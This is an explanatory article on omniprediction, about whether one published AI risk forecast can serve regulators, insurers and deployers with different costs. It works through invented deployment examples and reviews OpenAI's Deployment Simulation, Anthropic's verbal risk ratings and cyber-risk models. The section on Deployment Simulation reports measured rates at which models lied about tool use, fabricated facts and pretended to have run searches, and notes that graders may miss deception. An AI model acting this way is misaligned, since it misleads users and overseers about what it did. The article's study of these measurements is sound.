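# Can one published AI risk forecast serve users with different costs? Omniprediction and its limits

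## What it means for one forecast to serve many users

Omniprediction is a guarantee in machine learning theory for a forecast that many people use for different purposes. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that is trained once. Its probabilities let every user in a broad class, whatever their costs, act nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed comparison set. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai, Reingold, Sharan and Wieder, 2021) introduced the idea.

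Forecasts of harm from AI systems have this same mix of readers. Suppose a lab publishes the probability that an AI deployment will cause a serious incident. A regulator might use the figure to decide where to require safeguards, an insurer to set a premium, and the company running the system to decide when to switch it off. The same forecasting error harms these readers to different degrees, and the lab may not know how much. The omniprediction literature mostly deals with other settings, such as medicine and weather. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) comes close to AI risk with an example in which users of a language model receive a probability that its output contains an error and decide whether to trust it. Applying the guarantee to AI incidents is an extrapolation from this work, and the AI example below is constructed.

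A machine learning developer usually starts by choosing a loss function, a formula for how bad each mistake is, and trains a model to minimize it. This works badly when the developer doesn't know at training time how bad each mistake will be, or when that differs between users. In a medical example from Gopalan and colleagues, a person who may have an infectious disease needs to know whether they can go out for a stroll and whether they can go to work in a nursing home. Both decisions depend on the same probability of infection, but the consequences of a mistake are very different.

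A model trained for one set of costs may be little help with another. For example, an outcome might have probability a/(a+b), where a and b are two measured features of a case. A user who wants to act when the probability is above 50% must separate the cases along the line a = b, and a user who wants to act when it is above 25% must separate them along the line b = 3a. A user can't work out the second line from the first alone, but can work out both from the probability.

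Meteorologists have long worked with probabilities for this reason. Wilks, of Cornell University, calls the probabilistic format essential for separating the forecaster's role from that of the people who decide. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) describes omniprediction similarly, as separating forecasting from choosing how to act on a forecast. This separation needs care, however, because a good average accuracy score may not show which model is better for a particular user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learned one on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power, and found that their ranking could change even between similar-looking tasks.

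### The basic terms, and three users

The *context*, x, is what is known about a case before the outcome: which AI model is running, in what kind of deployment, and with what permissions. The *outcome*, y, is 1 if a defined incident happens and 0 if it does not. A *predictor* p is a function that gives each context a forecast probability p(x) that the incident will happen. Each user takes an *action*, and their *loss function* ℓ measures how bad each action is for them under each outcome. Under the *best-response rule*, a user takes the action that would minimise their expected loss if the forecast were the true probability.

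In an invented example of 1,000 deployments, 500 are chat assistants, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident. The other 500 are agents with system access (AI systems that can run commands on a company's machines), each with a 10% chance. On average, the chat assistants will have 10 incidents and the agents will have 50.

The regulator can pay 1 per deployment for safeguards that prevent an incident costing 20. If the chance of an incident is q, going without safeguards costs 20q on average, so safeguards are cheaper when q is above 5%. At exactly 5% the two options cost the same, and this regulator does not buy them.

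The deployer can pay 2 to pause a deployment and avoid an incident that would cost it 25, so its threshold is 2/25, or 8%.

The insurer pays 100 per claim and charges a premium of 100 times the forecast. It has no threshold, because every change in the forecast changes the premium.

Each user calculates as if the other users have not acted, because their actions would change the risk that the user is trying to forecast. The regulator assumes that nobody has paused deployment, and the deployer assumes that nobody has imposed safeguards.

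The regulator and the deployer follow a standard model from weather economics. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) describe each user by one number, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avert. If the forecast is reliable, a user should protect when the probability exceeds that ratio. They compared single yes-or-no forecasts, which have one threshold built in and suit the users who share it, with graded probabilities from a set of 14 model runs. For one-day forecasts, the probabilities were worth more to most users, except those with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. For forecasts five or more days ahead, they were worth more to almost all users.

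### Convex, Lipschitz and proper losses

The guarantee never covers every imaginable loss, and three properties recur in statements of what it does cover.

A loss function is *convex* if the loss at the midpoint of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared loss, (y − t)² for an action t and outcome y, is the standard example. If no incident occurs (y = 0), the actions 0.2 and 0.6 have losses of 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20, while their midpoint, 0.4, has a loss of 0.16.

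A loss is *Lipschitz* if it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the action. Suppose the regulator can require any share t of the full safeguards, from 0 to 1, and that cost and protection both scale with t. Its loss is then t + 20y(1 − t). Raising t by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if there is no incident (y = 0) and subtracts 1.9 if there is one (y = 1), so the loss changes by at most 19 times the change in t. The loss is also convex, because it is a straight line in t for each outcome. A fine that jumps from zero to its full amount once t drops below one half would not be Lipschitz.

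When the action is itself a reported probability, a loss is *proper* if reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives squared loss, known in forecasting as the Brier score, as a leading example. For an agent with a 10% chance of an incident, the expected Brier score is 0.0900 for a report of 10% and rises to 0.0916 for a report of 6%. Absolute loss, |y − t|, is not proper. For the same agent, a truthful report of 10% has an expected loss of 0.18, while a report of zero has an expected loss of 0.10, the lowest possible.

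Properness restricts users less than it seems to. Raeth and Ludwig point out that any bounded cost function becomes a proper loss once the user best-responds to the forecast. For example, when the regulator applies its 5% rule to a forecast probability, the resulting cost is a proper loss in the forecast. It is not strictly proper, since forecasts of 2% and 4.9% lead to the same decision and the same cost. It also jumps at 5%, although the regulator's cost is smooth in the amount of safeguarding. A single user's loss can therefore be Lipschitz in the action but discontinuous in the forecast, which matters for which losses the guarantee can cover.

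Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper loss (technical conditions aside) is a weighted mixture of the losses of threshold users like these two, with one threshold loss for each cut-off between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all the cut-offs equally. So a forecast that beats another at every cut-off is better for every user who best-responds, but a forecast with a better Brier score may still be worse at the 5% cut-off, the only one the regulator cares about.

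### Why the true probability suits everyone

Let p*(x) be the true probability of the outcome in context x. If the published forecast were p*, no user could do better with any other rule based on the same context.

Among cases with context x, the outcome happens with probability p*(x). The best response to p*(x) is, by definition, the action with the lowest expected loss at that probability, so no other action has a lower average loss in those cases. This holds in every context, so it also holds on average over all contexts. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for every loss function and every benchmark class, without requiring the loss to be convex, smooth or proper.

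In the example, a regulator that knows the true probabilities spends 500 to safeguard the 500 agents. It leaves the chat assistants alone, and their 10 expected incidents cost it 200, for a total of 700. The deployer spends 1,000 to pause the agents and expects to lose 250 on the chat assistants (10 incidents at 25 each), for a total of 1,250. The insurer charges 2 for each chat assistant and 10 for each agent. It collects 6,000, which equals its expected claims, and breaks even on both groups.

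A regulator with perfect foresight would safeguard only the deployments that were going to fail, at an average cost of 60. Zhu and colleagues measure a forecast by how much of the gap it closes between ignoring forecasts and having perfect ones. The true probabilities close 32% of the regulator's gap and 18% of the deployer's. Most of the remaining gap looks like chance to anyone who sees only the context.

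Nobody knows p*. If there were only two kinds of deployment, we could eventually estimate it by counting incidents. But real contexts are much more specific, and a particular model with particular permissions in a particular company's systems may occur only once. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, note that there is generally no way to verify a forecast for a single case like this, and that it is unclear whether such probabilities are even philosophically coherent. An outsider can only check an average over a group of cases.

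Assuming that p* exists and varies smoothly does not make it much easier to estimate. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classical bound for contexts described by k numbers. In the worst case, the average error in estimating p* from n past cases shrinks no faster than n raised to the power −1/(k+2). At that rate, with ten numbers per context, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data. Gibbs and Tibshirani also show that, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the user harmed most by relying on a forecast p instead of p* loses at most twice the average distance between the two, and at least 1/210 of the square of that distance. A forecast can therefore give every possible user a nearly perfect decision only if it is close to p*.

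### The guarantee

Omniprediction replaces that promise with a weaker one. It fixes in advance a *benchmark class* C, a set of alternative rules each of which maps contexts to actions, and requires the forecast to do nearly as well as the best of them. The class might hold simple decision trees, linear scoring rules or neural networks of a given size. It also fixes a class L of loss functions. In the form that Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, use, a predictor p is an omnipredictor for L and C with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in L,

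E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

Here E is the average over cases, and k is the best-response rule for the loss ℓ. Losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The left side is a user's average loss when they act as if the forecast were correct. The right side is the average loss they would have had with the best rule in the benchmark class, plus a small allowance ε.

The definition is demanding because the predictor is chosen first and stays fixed. The user's loss is chosen second and the best benchmark rule last, so the regulator's strongest rival rule can differ from the deployer's. Decisions based on the forecast must do about as well as each of these rules, and nobody retrains the predictor or returns to the data for a new user. Kanade (2026) stresses in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* that k takes only the forecast as input, never the context.

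"Near-optimal" therefore means close to the best rule in C, which may be worse than the decision p* would support. If C contains only crude rules, an omnipredictor may be crude too, and it may do worse than a good rule that a user already has from outside C. Readers need to know what the benchmark class contains before they can interpret ε.

### A calibrated forecast that helps nobody decide

The most familiar test of a probability forecast is *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v, the outcome occurs in a share v of the cases it gives probability v. For example, a lab is calibrated at 6% if 6% of the deployments it rates at 6% have an incident.

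Suppose the lab forecasts a 6% risk of an incident for every deployment. Sixty incidents are expected among 1,000 deployments, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it *pools* cases of different risk by giving them all their average. Because 6% is above the regulator's 5% threshold, the regulator safeguards every deployment, at a total cost of 1,000. The deployer's threshold is 8%, so it pauses nothing and bears 60 expected incidents at a cost of 25 each, or 1,500 in total.

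| Expected total loss | True probabilities | Uniform 6% | Always act | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Deployer | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Both users get the same result as if they had ignored the forecast and picked the better of "always act" and "never act". The insurer charges 6 for every deployment and collects 6,000, so it still breaks even overall, but it now charges 4 too much for each chat assistant and 4 too little for each agent.

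Collina and colleagues show that a user who best-responds to a calibrated forecast does at least as well as with any other rule that takes only the forecast as input. They also note that when the forecast is constant, those other rules are constant too. In that case, the guarantee is the omniprediction inequality with a very limited benchmark class. The uniform 6% forecast is an omnipredictor for the regulator and the deployer, with ε equal to zero, when the only benchmark rules are "always act" and "never act".

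If the class also includes the rule "act on agents and leave chat assistants alone", the forecast falls short, because the regulator loses 1,000 when it could have lost 700. The shortfall is 0.3 per deployment, or 0.015 after dividing by the regulator's largest possible loss of 20. The deployer's shortfall, scaled the same way, is 0.01. A lab that promised ε = 0.02 against the richer class could therefore publish the uniform forecast and keep its promise. When incidents are rare, most of the scale from 0 to 1 goes unused, so a tolerance that looks strict can allow a forecast with no information about which deployments are dangerous.

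The natural fix is to require the forecast to be calibrated within each of many groups, in this case for chat assistants and agents separately. This stronger condition is called multicalibration, and Gopalan and colleagues used it to build the first omnipredictors.

Casacuberta and colleagues show that an omnipredictor need not be calibrated, or even right on average. If one forecast is an omnipredictor, so is any forecast that lies between it and p* in every context, because moving towards the truth cannot hurt a user who best-responds. One can therefore correct a forecast where it is too high, leave it alone where it is too low, and produce an omnipredictor with a biased average. For benchmark classes that cannot detect some hidden yes-or-no pattern in the outcomes, they construct forecasts that are omnipredictors for all convex, Lipschitz losses but whose average misses the true average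 by at least 25 percentage points.

The same thing can happen among the 1,000 deployments. If the forecast for chat assistants is lowered from the uniform 6% to their true 2%, and agents stay at 6%, the average forecast falls to 4% while the true rate is 6%, and the figure for agents is badly miscalibrated. Yet the regulator now acts on the right deployments and pays 700, the lowest total achievable from the context. The deployer still pauses nothing and still pays 1,500. The insurer, however, collects 4,000 in premiums against 6,000 in expected claims.

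## What published AI risk estimates contain today

To train an omnipredictor, a developer needs past cases, each with its context and outcome. The outcome must be defined clearly enough to tell whether it happened, and the forecast must be a number that can differ between contexts. A user who wants to check the forecast later also needs the outcomes of new cases.

The main published estimates of AI harm were not designed as omnipredictors, and each lacks numbers, variation with context, or enough outcomes to test it on. OpenAI publishes numerical forecasts and compares them with what happened, but it gives one overall rate for each kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic rates catastrophic risks in words. Researchers at SaferAI and other organisations have built numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that vary with context, but they have very few outcomes to test them on.

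### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Before releasing a model, AI developers usually test it on prompts chosen because they are difficult or made earlier models misbehave. The failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes an alternative called Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical details.

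OpenAI takes a random sample of past conversations with an existing model and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The model awaiting release writes the next reply. A separate grading model checks that reply against a written description of each misbehaviour. If this grader flags 20 replies out of 200,000 for some behaviour, the forecast is about 10 per 100,000. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real replies and compares the two rates.

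Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out enterprise accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and companies that connect their own software to the models, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content or vulnerable users, such as helping with violent crime or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to be working in the background.

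The team registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions. For the earlier models, the team made its predictions in retrospect.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20 behaviours.

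| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Earlier rate for GPT-5.2 | Observed rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the largest forecast error for GPT-5.4.

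An alternative to simulation is to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches using log loss, a proper loss that heavily penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to something that then happens. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than the assumption of no change. It did much better on lying about tools, where the rate had tripled, but it did worse on fabricated facts by a slightly larger margin, and also did worse on calculator hacking. These three behaviours account for most of the result.

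Whether the simulation helps therefore depends on the user. Suppose a company would switch off web browsing if calculator hacking exceeded 10 per 100,000 replies. The simulation would have told it to leave browsing on, which was the wrong decision, while the old GPT-5.2 rate would have led it to the right one. Now suppose another company would add human checks if lies about tools exceeded 100 per 100,000. For this company the simulation gives the right answer and the old rate gives the wrong one. (Both companies and their cut-offs are invented.)

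OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, because developers most need to know about these. For them, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI currently uses Challenging Prompts for launch decisions.

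This is encouraging, but 92% is only 12 out of 13 cases, and 54% is 7 out of 13. All 13 cases concern harmful content, and nine come from the retrospective studies. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change a lot, so readers can't limit themselves to the forecasts where the method does best.

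The large errors may be fixable. To find their source, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in real use. The replayed rates differed, and that difference accounted for most of the worst errors. Without it, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The replay used different software from the live product, a problem the team says it has since addressed.

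### The test with coding agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools to read files, run commands and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. In a trial, the team used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. The model simulating the tools could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

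To measure realism, the evaluation showed a judge model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additional information, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result shows that the sessions look real to a judge model, not that the forecasts are accurate. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself provides some evidence of accuracy, since it gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues give no observed rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with this. For now, the forecasts with a record of observed outcomes are about chat, although agents can do more damage.

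### One rate for every conversation

Deployment Simulation produces one rate per behaviour for a whole deployment, so a conversation about a school essay and one about a user's medication get the same forecast. Like the uniform 6% in the earlier example, this forecast is pooled, so a user can't learn from it which conversations to worry about.

The data behind the rates could support more detailed estimates. Each replayed conversation has a graded reply and a context, which is everything said before that reply. OpenAI could sort the conversations by topic, language or available tools and publish a rate for each group, or it could train a predictor on them directly. The published work does neither.

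Most of the behaviours are so rare that dividing a sample into groups leaves few cases in each. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies contains about 20 flagged cases, or an average of one in each of 20 equal groups. OpenAI says even the overall rates can't be expected to capture behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The recorded outcome also differs from the losses that users care about. It is a grader's label on a single reply, whereas an insurer pays when a customer suffers damage, and most false statements about a web search harm nobody. To use these rates, the insurer would need a second estimate of how often a flagged reply leads to an insurance claim.

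Another weakness is that the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If the grader misses some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will agree. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, and that catching deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which may be harder to read in future models.

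Outsiders such as regulators or rival forecasters can run a weaker version of the method to produce rough figures without OpenAI's private records. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

### What "very low" leaves out

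Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats of much more serious harm and rates the risk of each in words. It rates the risk from AI systems that automate research and development as "very low", a conclusion that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found inadequately supported. The rating is "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for help with new types of such weapons.

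In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for previous models. In August, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

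A best-response rule requires a numerical probability, so users can't apply it to a forecast that only calls a risk "low". The regulator's threshold for acting is 5% and the deployer's is 8%. If "low" means 1%, neither should act, but if it means 6%, the regulator should act and the deployer should not. The insurer also needs a number, because it sets its premium by multiplying the probability by 100. For a catastrophe the thresholds would be far smaller, perhaps one in a thousand for one user and one in a million for another, and "very low" could describe a risk above or below either threshold.

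Readers can translate the word into a number, but each then acts on their own forecast, which only imprecisely reflects what the lab knows. In April, for example, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" but believed it had gone up. Readers could not have learned of the increase from the rating without the comparison Anthropic added.

The August rating has a different problem. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic explained in the August document that its individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

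That could be the right adjustment for a user who minimises expected loss. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that the chance of some disaster is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that this analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 50%. The overall probability is then about 0.6%, six times the original figure. But "low" might also include a safety margin. A user who applies their own costs to a forecast that already includes such a margin will be cautious twice. A user who sees only the word "low" can't tell which adjustment was made.

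The August report outlines a calculation. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divides the risk into several types of misalignment. For each type, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This formula would give expected harm if its terms were numbers, but Anthropic uses judgements such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and there is no rule for multiplying those. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

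Verbal forecasts can be useful in principle. If a lab rated hundreds of deployments as "low" risk and somebody counted how many had incidents, users could replace the word with that share. A scale of five words would then work as well as a forecast limited to five numbers.

Anthropic's ratings don't allow this, because there are only a few of them and nobody can readily observe their outcomes. Each February rating covers the company's activities as a whole, so the context never varies within a report. For sabotage, Anthropic is mainly concerned with acts that could greatly increase the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by half or more. Nobody can record whether such an increase in probability happened.

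Forecasters can express uncertainty better with a range of probabilities than with words. The best argument for words is the reasonable concern that a precise number would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but a range also avoids this. A range of 0.1% to 1% is very vague, yet a regulator with a 5% threshold can still use it to decide not to act. Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed something similar for AI, with likelihood levels that each correspond to a stated band of odds. Only users whose threshold falls inside the band would be unable to decide from it.

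### Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Two papers from December 2025 try to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al.) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al.) applies it to nine types of cyberattack.

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The taxonomies in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, which the researchers narrow down using historical data, plausibility and the ways in which AI is likely to help.
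2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world with little or no use of AI, from past incidents and threat reports.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI system could help. The cyber models use Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of computer security tasks.
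5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of yearly damage.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attempt has three steps with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. That makes 20 successful attacks a year, and at $50,000 each the expected damage is $1 million. If AI raises the last probability from 10% to 20%, the damage doubles. The model multiplies its factors, so errors multiply too. If four factors are each 1.5 times too high, the total is about five times too high.

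The expert survey covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each factor at each level of AI capability. A set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

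The experts' estimates differed a lot, especially on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert's figure for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline.

To cover thousands of estimates across the nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where its estimates can be compared with human ones, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human experts' estimates than with the model's. An insurer that based its premium on the human estimates could therefore charge ten times as much as one that used the model's.

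In the models, AI systems available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that can solve all the benchmark tasks raised it considerably further. Murray and colleagues say that readers should not treat these results as a forecast and should not yet use the exact numbers for decisions. The inputs are also out of date, because "current" AI means a system that solves 55% of the Cybench tasks. That was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, which predates the Mythos models.

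These models handle context better than Deployment Simulation does, but outcomes less well. Their estimates vary with the type of attack and the AI system's abilities, so users can look up the case that concerns them. The estimates are in dollars, which suits insurers. But Murray and colleagues write in their methodology paper that very little data exists on harm that can be directly linked to AI, which makes the models hard to validate.

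The only direct test in that paper was of the review process. The researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and that badly wrong baseline figures are noticeable. It provides little evidence about estimates of what AI will add.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still worth publishing because they can turn out wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses barely change, that counts against the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. This is a good reason to prefer numbers to words, but an omnipredictor needs much more. Each scenario produces only one total per year, and nobody will ever observe what that total would have been without AI.

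### Predicting success on individual tasks

Capability forecasts are easier to check than harm forecasts. In a capability forecast, the context is a task and the outcome is whether the AI system completes it, so anyone with access to the system can run the task again.

The cyber models contain a simple forecast of this kind. In the question Murray and colleagues put to experts, a benchmark's tasks are ordered by difficulty. A system at a given level solves the task at that level, and each easier task, more than 90% of the time, and it usually fails on harder tasks. A developer who knows a system's level therefore has a forecast of its chance of solving each task, either above 90% or below 50%.

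The strict order of difficulty is crude. A language model does much of the ranking, and although human experts largely agree with it, a system may still fail at a task people find easy. The researchers use the strict order as a simplification and say later work could relax it.

Two levels also aren't enough for every user. Suppose a company would pay an employee 10 to do a task, while an unnoticed failure by an AI system would cost it 100. Ignoring the price of the AI system, the company should use it if the chance of failure is below 10%, so a forecast of "above 90%" success is enough to decide. Another company that would also pay an employee 10, but would lose 1,000 from a failure, needs to know whether the chance of failure is below 1%, which the forecast doesn't show.

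A finer version would give each task its own probability and a clear outcome, and developers could test those probabilities by running the system as many times as their budgets allowed. Success on tasks therefore looks like the easiest of the estimates discussed here to try omniprediction on, though that is an inference from what the theory requires.

Such forecasts would need constant updating. According to Anthropic's August report, as quoted by Axios, its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a system solves nearly every task in a benchmark, the results can't distinguish it from a stronger one. An insurer also can't work out how many criminals will use a system to attack a client just from knowing that the system can find a software flaw.

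### What readers do with the estimates

AI companies mostly base their safety decisions on what their models can do. In their safety frameworks, they say they will apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability level in testing. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

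The rule also reflects the company's view of the costs. A regulator with different costs can't recover a probability from a result of "threshold not reached", just as it couldn't from a yes-or-no weather forecast.

Aviation has a numerical rule for risk. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. A risk estimate can be compared directly with that limit if it uses the same units, but not if it only says "very low".

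Published ratings are also not necessarily what the law requires. Anthropic says its February report may meet some regulatory requirements but is not meant to cover them all. Where a law such as California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, the company addresses it in separate compliance documents.

General standards offer limited help. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that most AI-specific risk standards date from before general-purpose systems and assume a narrow use. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an established guide for safety standards, defines risk by the probability and the severity of harm. A best-response rule needs these two separately, but a single word for "risk" combines them. Ziosi and colleagues focus on measures that reduce harm and leave out those that only transfer risk, such as insurance, so an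 insurer looking for usable estimates gets little from this work.

The table compares the estimates with what an omnipredictor needs.

| Estimate | Context | Outcome | Numerical? | Are outcomes observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation for ChatGPT | All conversations with a model together | A grader flags a reply for one of 20 behaviours | Yes | Yes, after release |
| Deployment Simulation for coding agents | All sessions with a model together | A grader flags misbehaviour in a session | Yes | For GPT-5.4, but not for the GPT-5.5 forecast |
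| Anthropic's risk ratings | The company's activities as a whole | A contribution to catastrophe | No | No |
| Cyber risk models | Type of attack and level of AI capability | Damage per year, in dollars | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Benchmark tasks in order of difficulty | Each task | The system solves the task | Only as above 90% or below 50% | Yes, by running the system |

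## How one predictor is trained to suit many losses

A developer can train an omnipredictor without knowing any user's costs. The training compares forecasts with outcomes in many groups of cases and removes the errors it finds. Two main proofs show that this is enough. The original, from 2021, applies to convex losses. The 2023 proof is shorter, does not need convexity, and gives a simple bound on what users lose if some errors remain.

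### Errors within groups

A forecast is *multiaccurate* if its average is right within each of a chosen set of groups. Let c(x) be 1 for cases in a group and 0 for all other cases. A predictor p is multiaccurate for a class C of such functions, with error α, if for every c in C

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α

Here y − p(x) is the forecast's error in a single case, so the left side is the group's total error divided by the number of cases overall. The definition also works for graded rules with values between −1 and 1, where it limits how strongly the rule can correlate with the forecast's errors.

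In the example of 1,000 deployments, a lab forecasts a 6% risk for all 1,000, while the true risk is 2% for the 500 chat assistants and 10% for the 500 agents. The forecast is 4 percentage points too low for agents, which are half of all cases, so their error is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The error for chat assistants is the same size in the other direction. The forecast is calibrated, but its multiaccuracy error is 0.02.

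This definition gives small groups little weight. If the forecast were 10 percentage points too low for a group containing 1% of deployments, the error for that group would be only 0.001.

*Multicalibration* is stricter. It requires the forecast to be right within each group at every forecast value v separately:

average over v of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α

When a lab gives every case the same forecast, the two conditions are identical, so the uniform 6% forecast also has a multicalibration error of 0.02. They differ when a group's errors at one forecast value cancel its errors at another. To see this, suppose that 50 of the chat assistants have a 20% risk and the other 450 have none. Chat assistants still average 2%. The lab now publishes these forecasts:

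| Deployments | Forecast | True risk | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 safe chat assistants | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| 50 agents | 1% | 10% | 5 |
| 50 risky chat assistants | 11% | 20% | 10 |
| 450 agents | 11% | 10% | 45 |

This forecast is calibrated, because we expect incidents in 5 of the 500 cases forecast at 1% and 55 of the 500 forecast at 11%. It is also multiaccurate, because it averages 2% for chat assistants and 10% for agents. But it is not multicalibrated, because 50 agents with a 10% risk are forecast at 1%. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls the combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy *calibrated multiaccuracy*.

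### The proof for convex losses

Researchers in algorithmic fairness developed multicalibration to protect subpopulations from unfair predictions, and its definition does not involve losses. In their 2021 paper, Gopalan and colleagues connected it to losses by restating it in terms of covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Under their definition, a predictor is multicalibrated if, among cases given the same forecast, the covariance between any benchmark rule's action and the outcome is at most α. Among those cases, the rule's action is then about the same on average whether or not the case ends in an incident.

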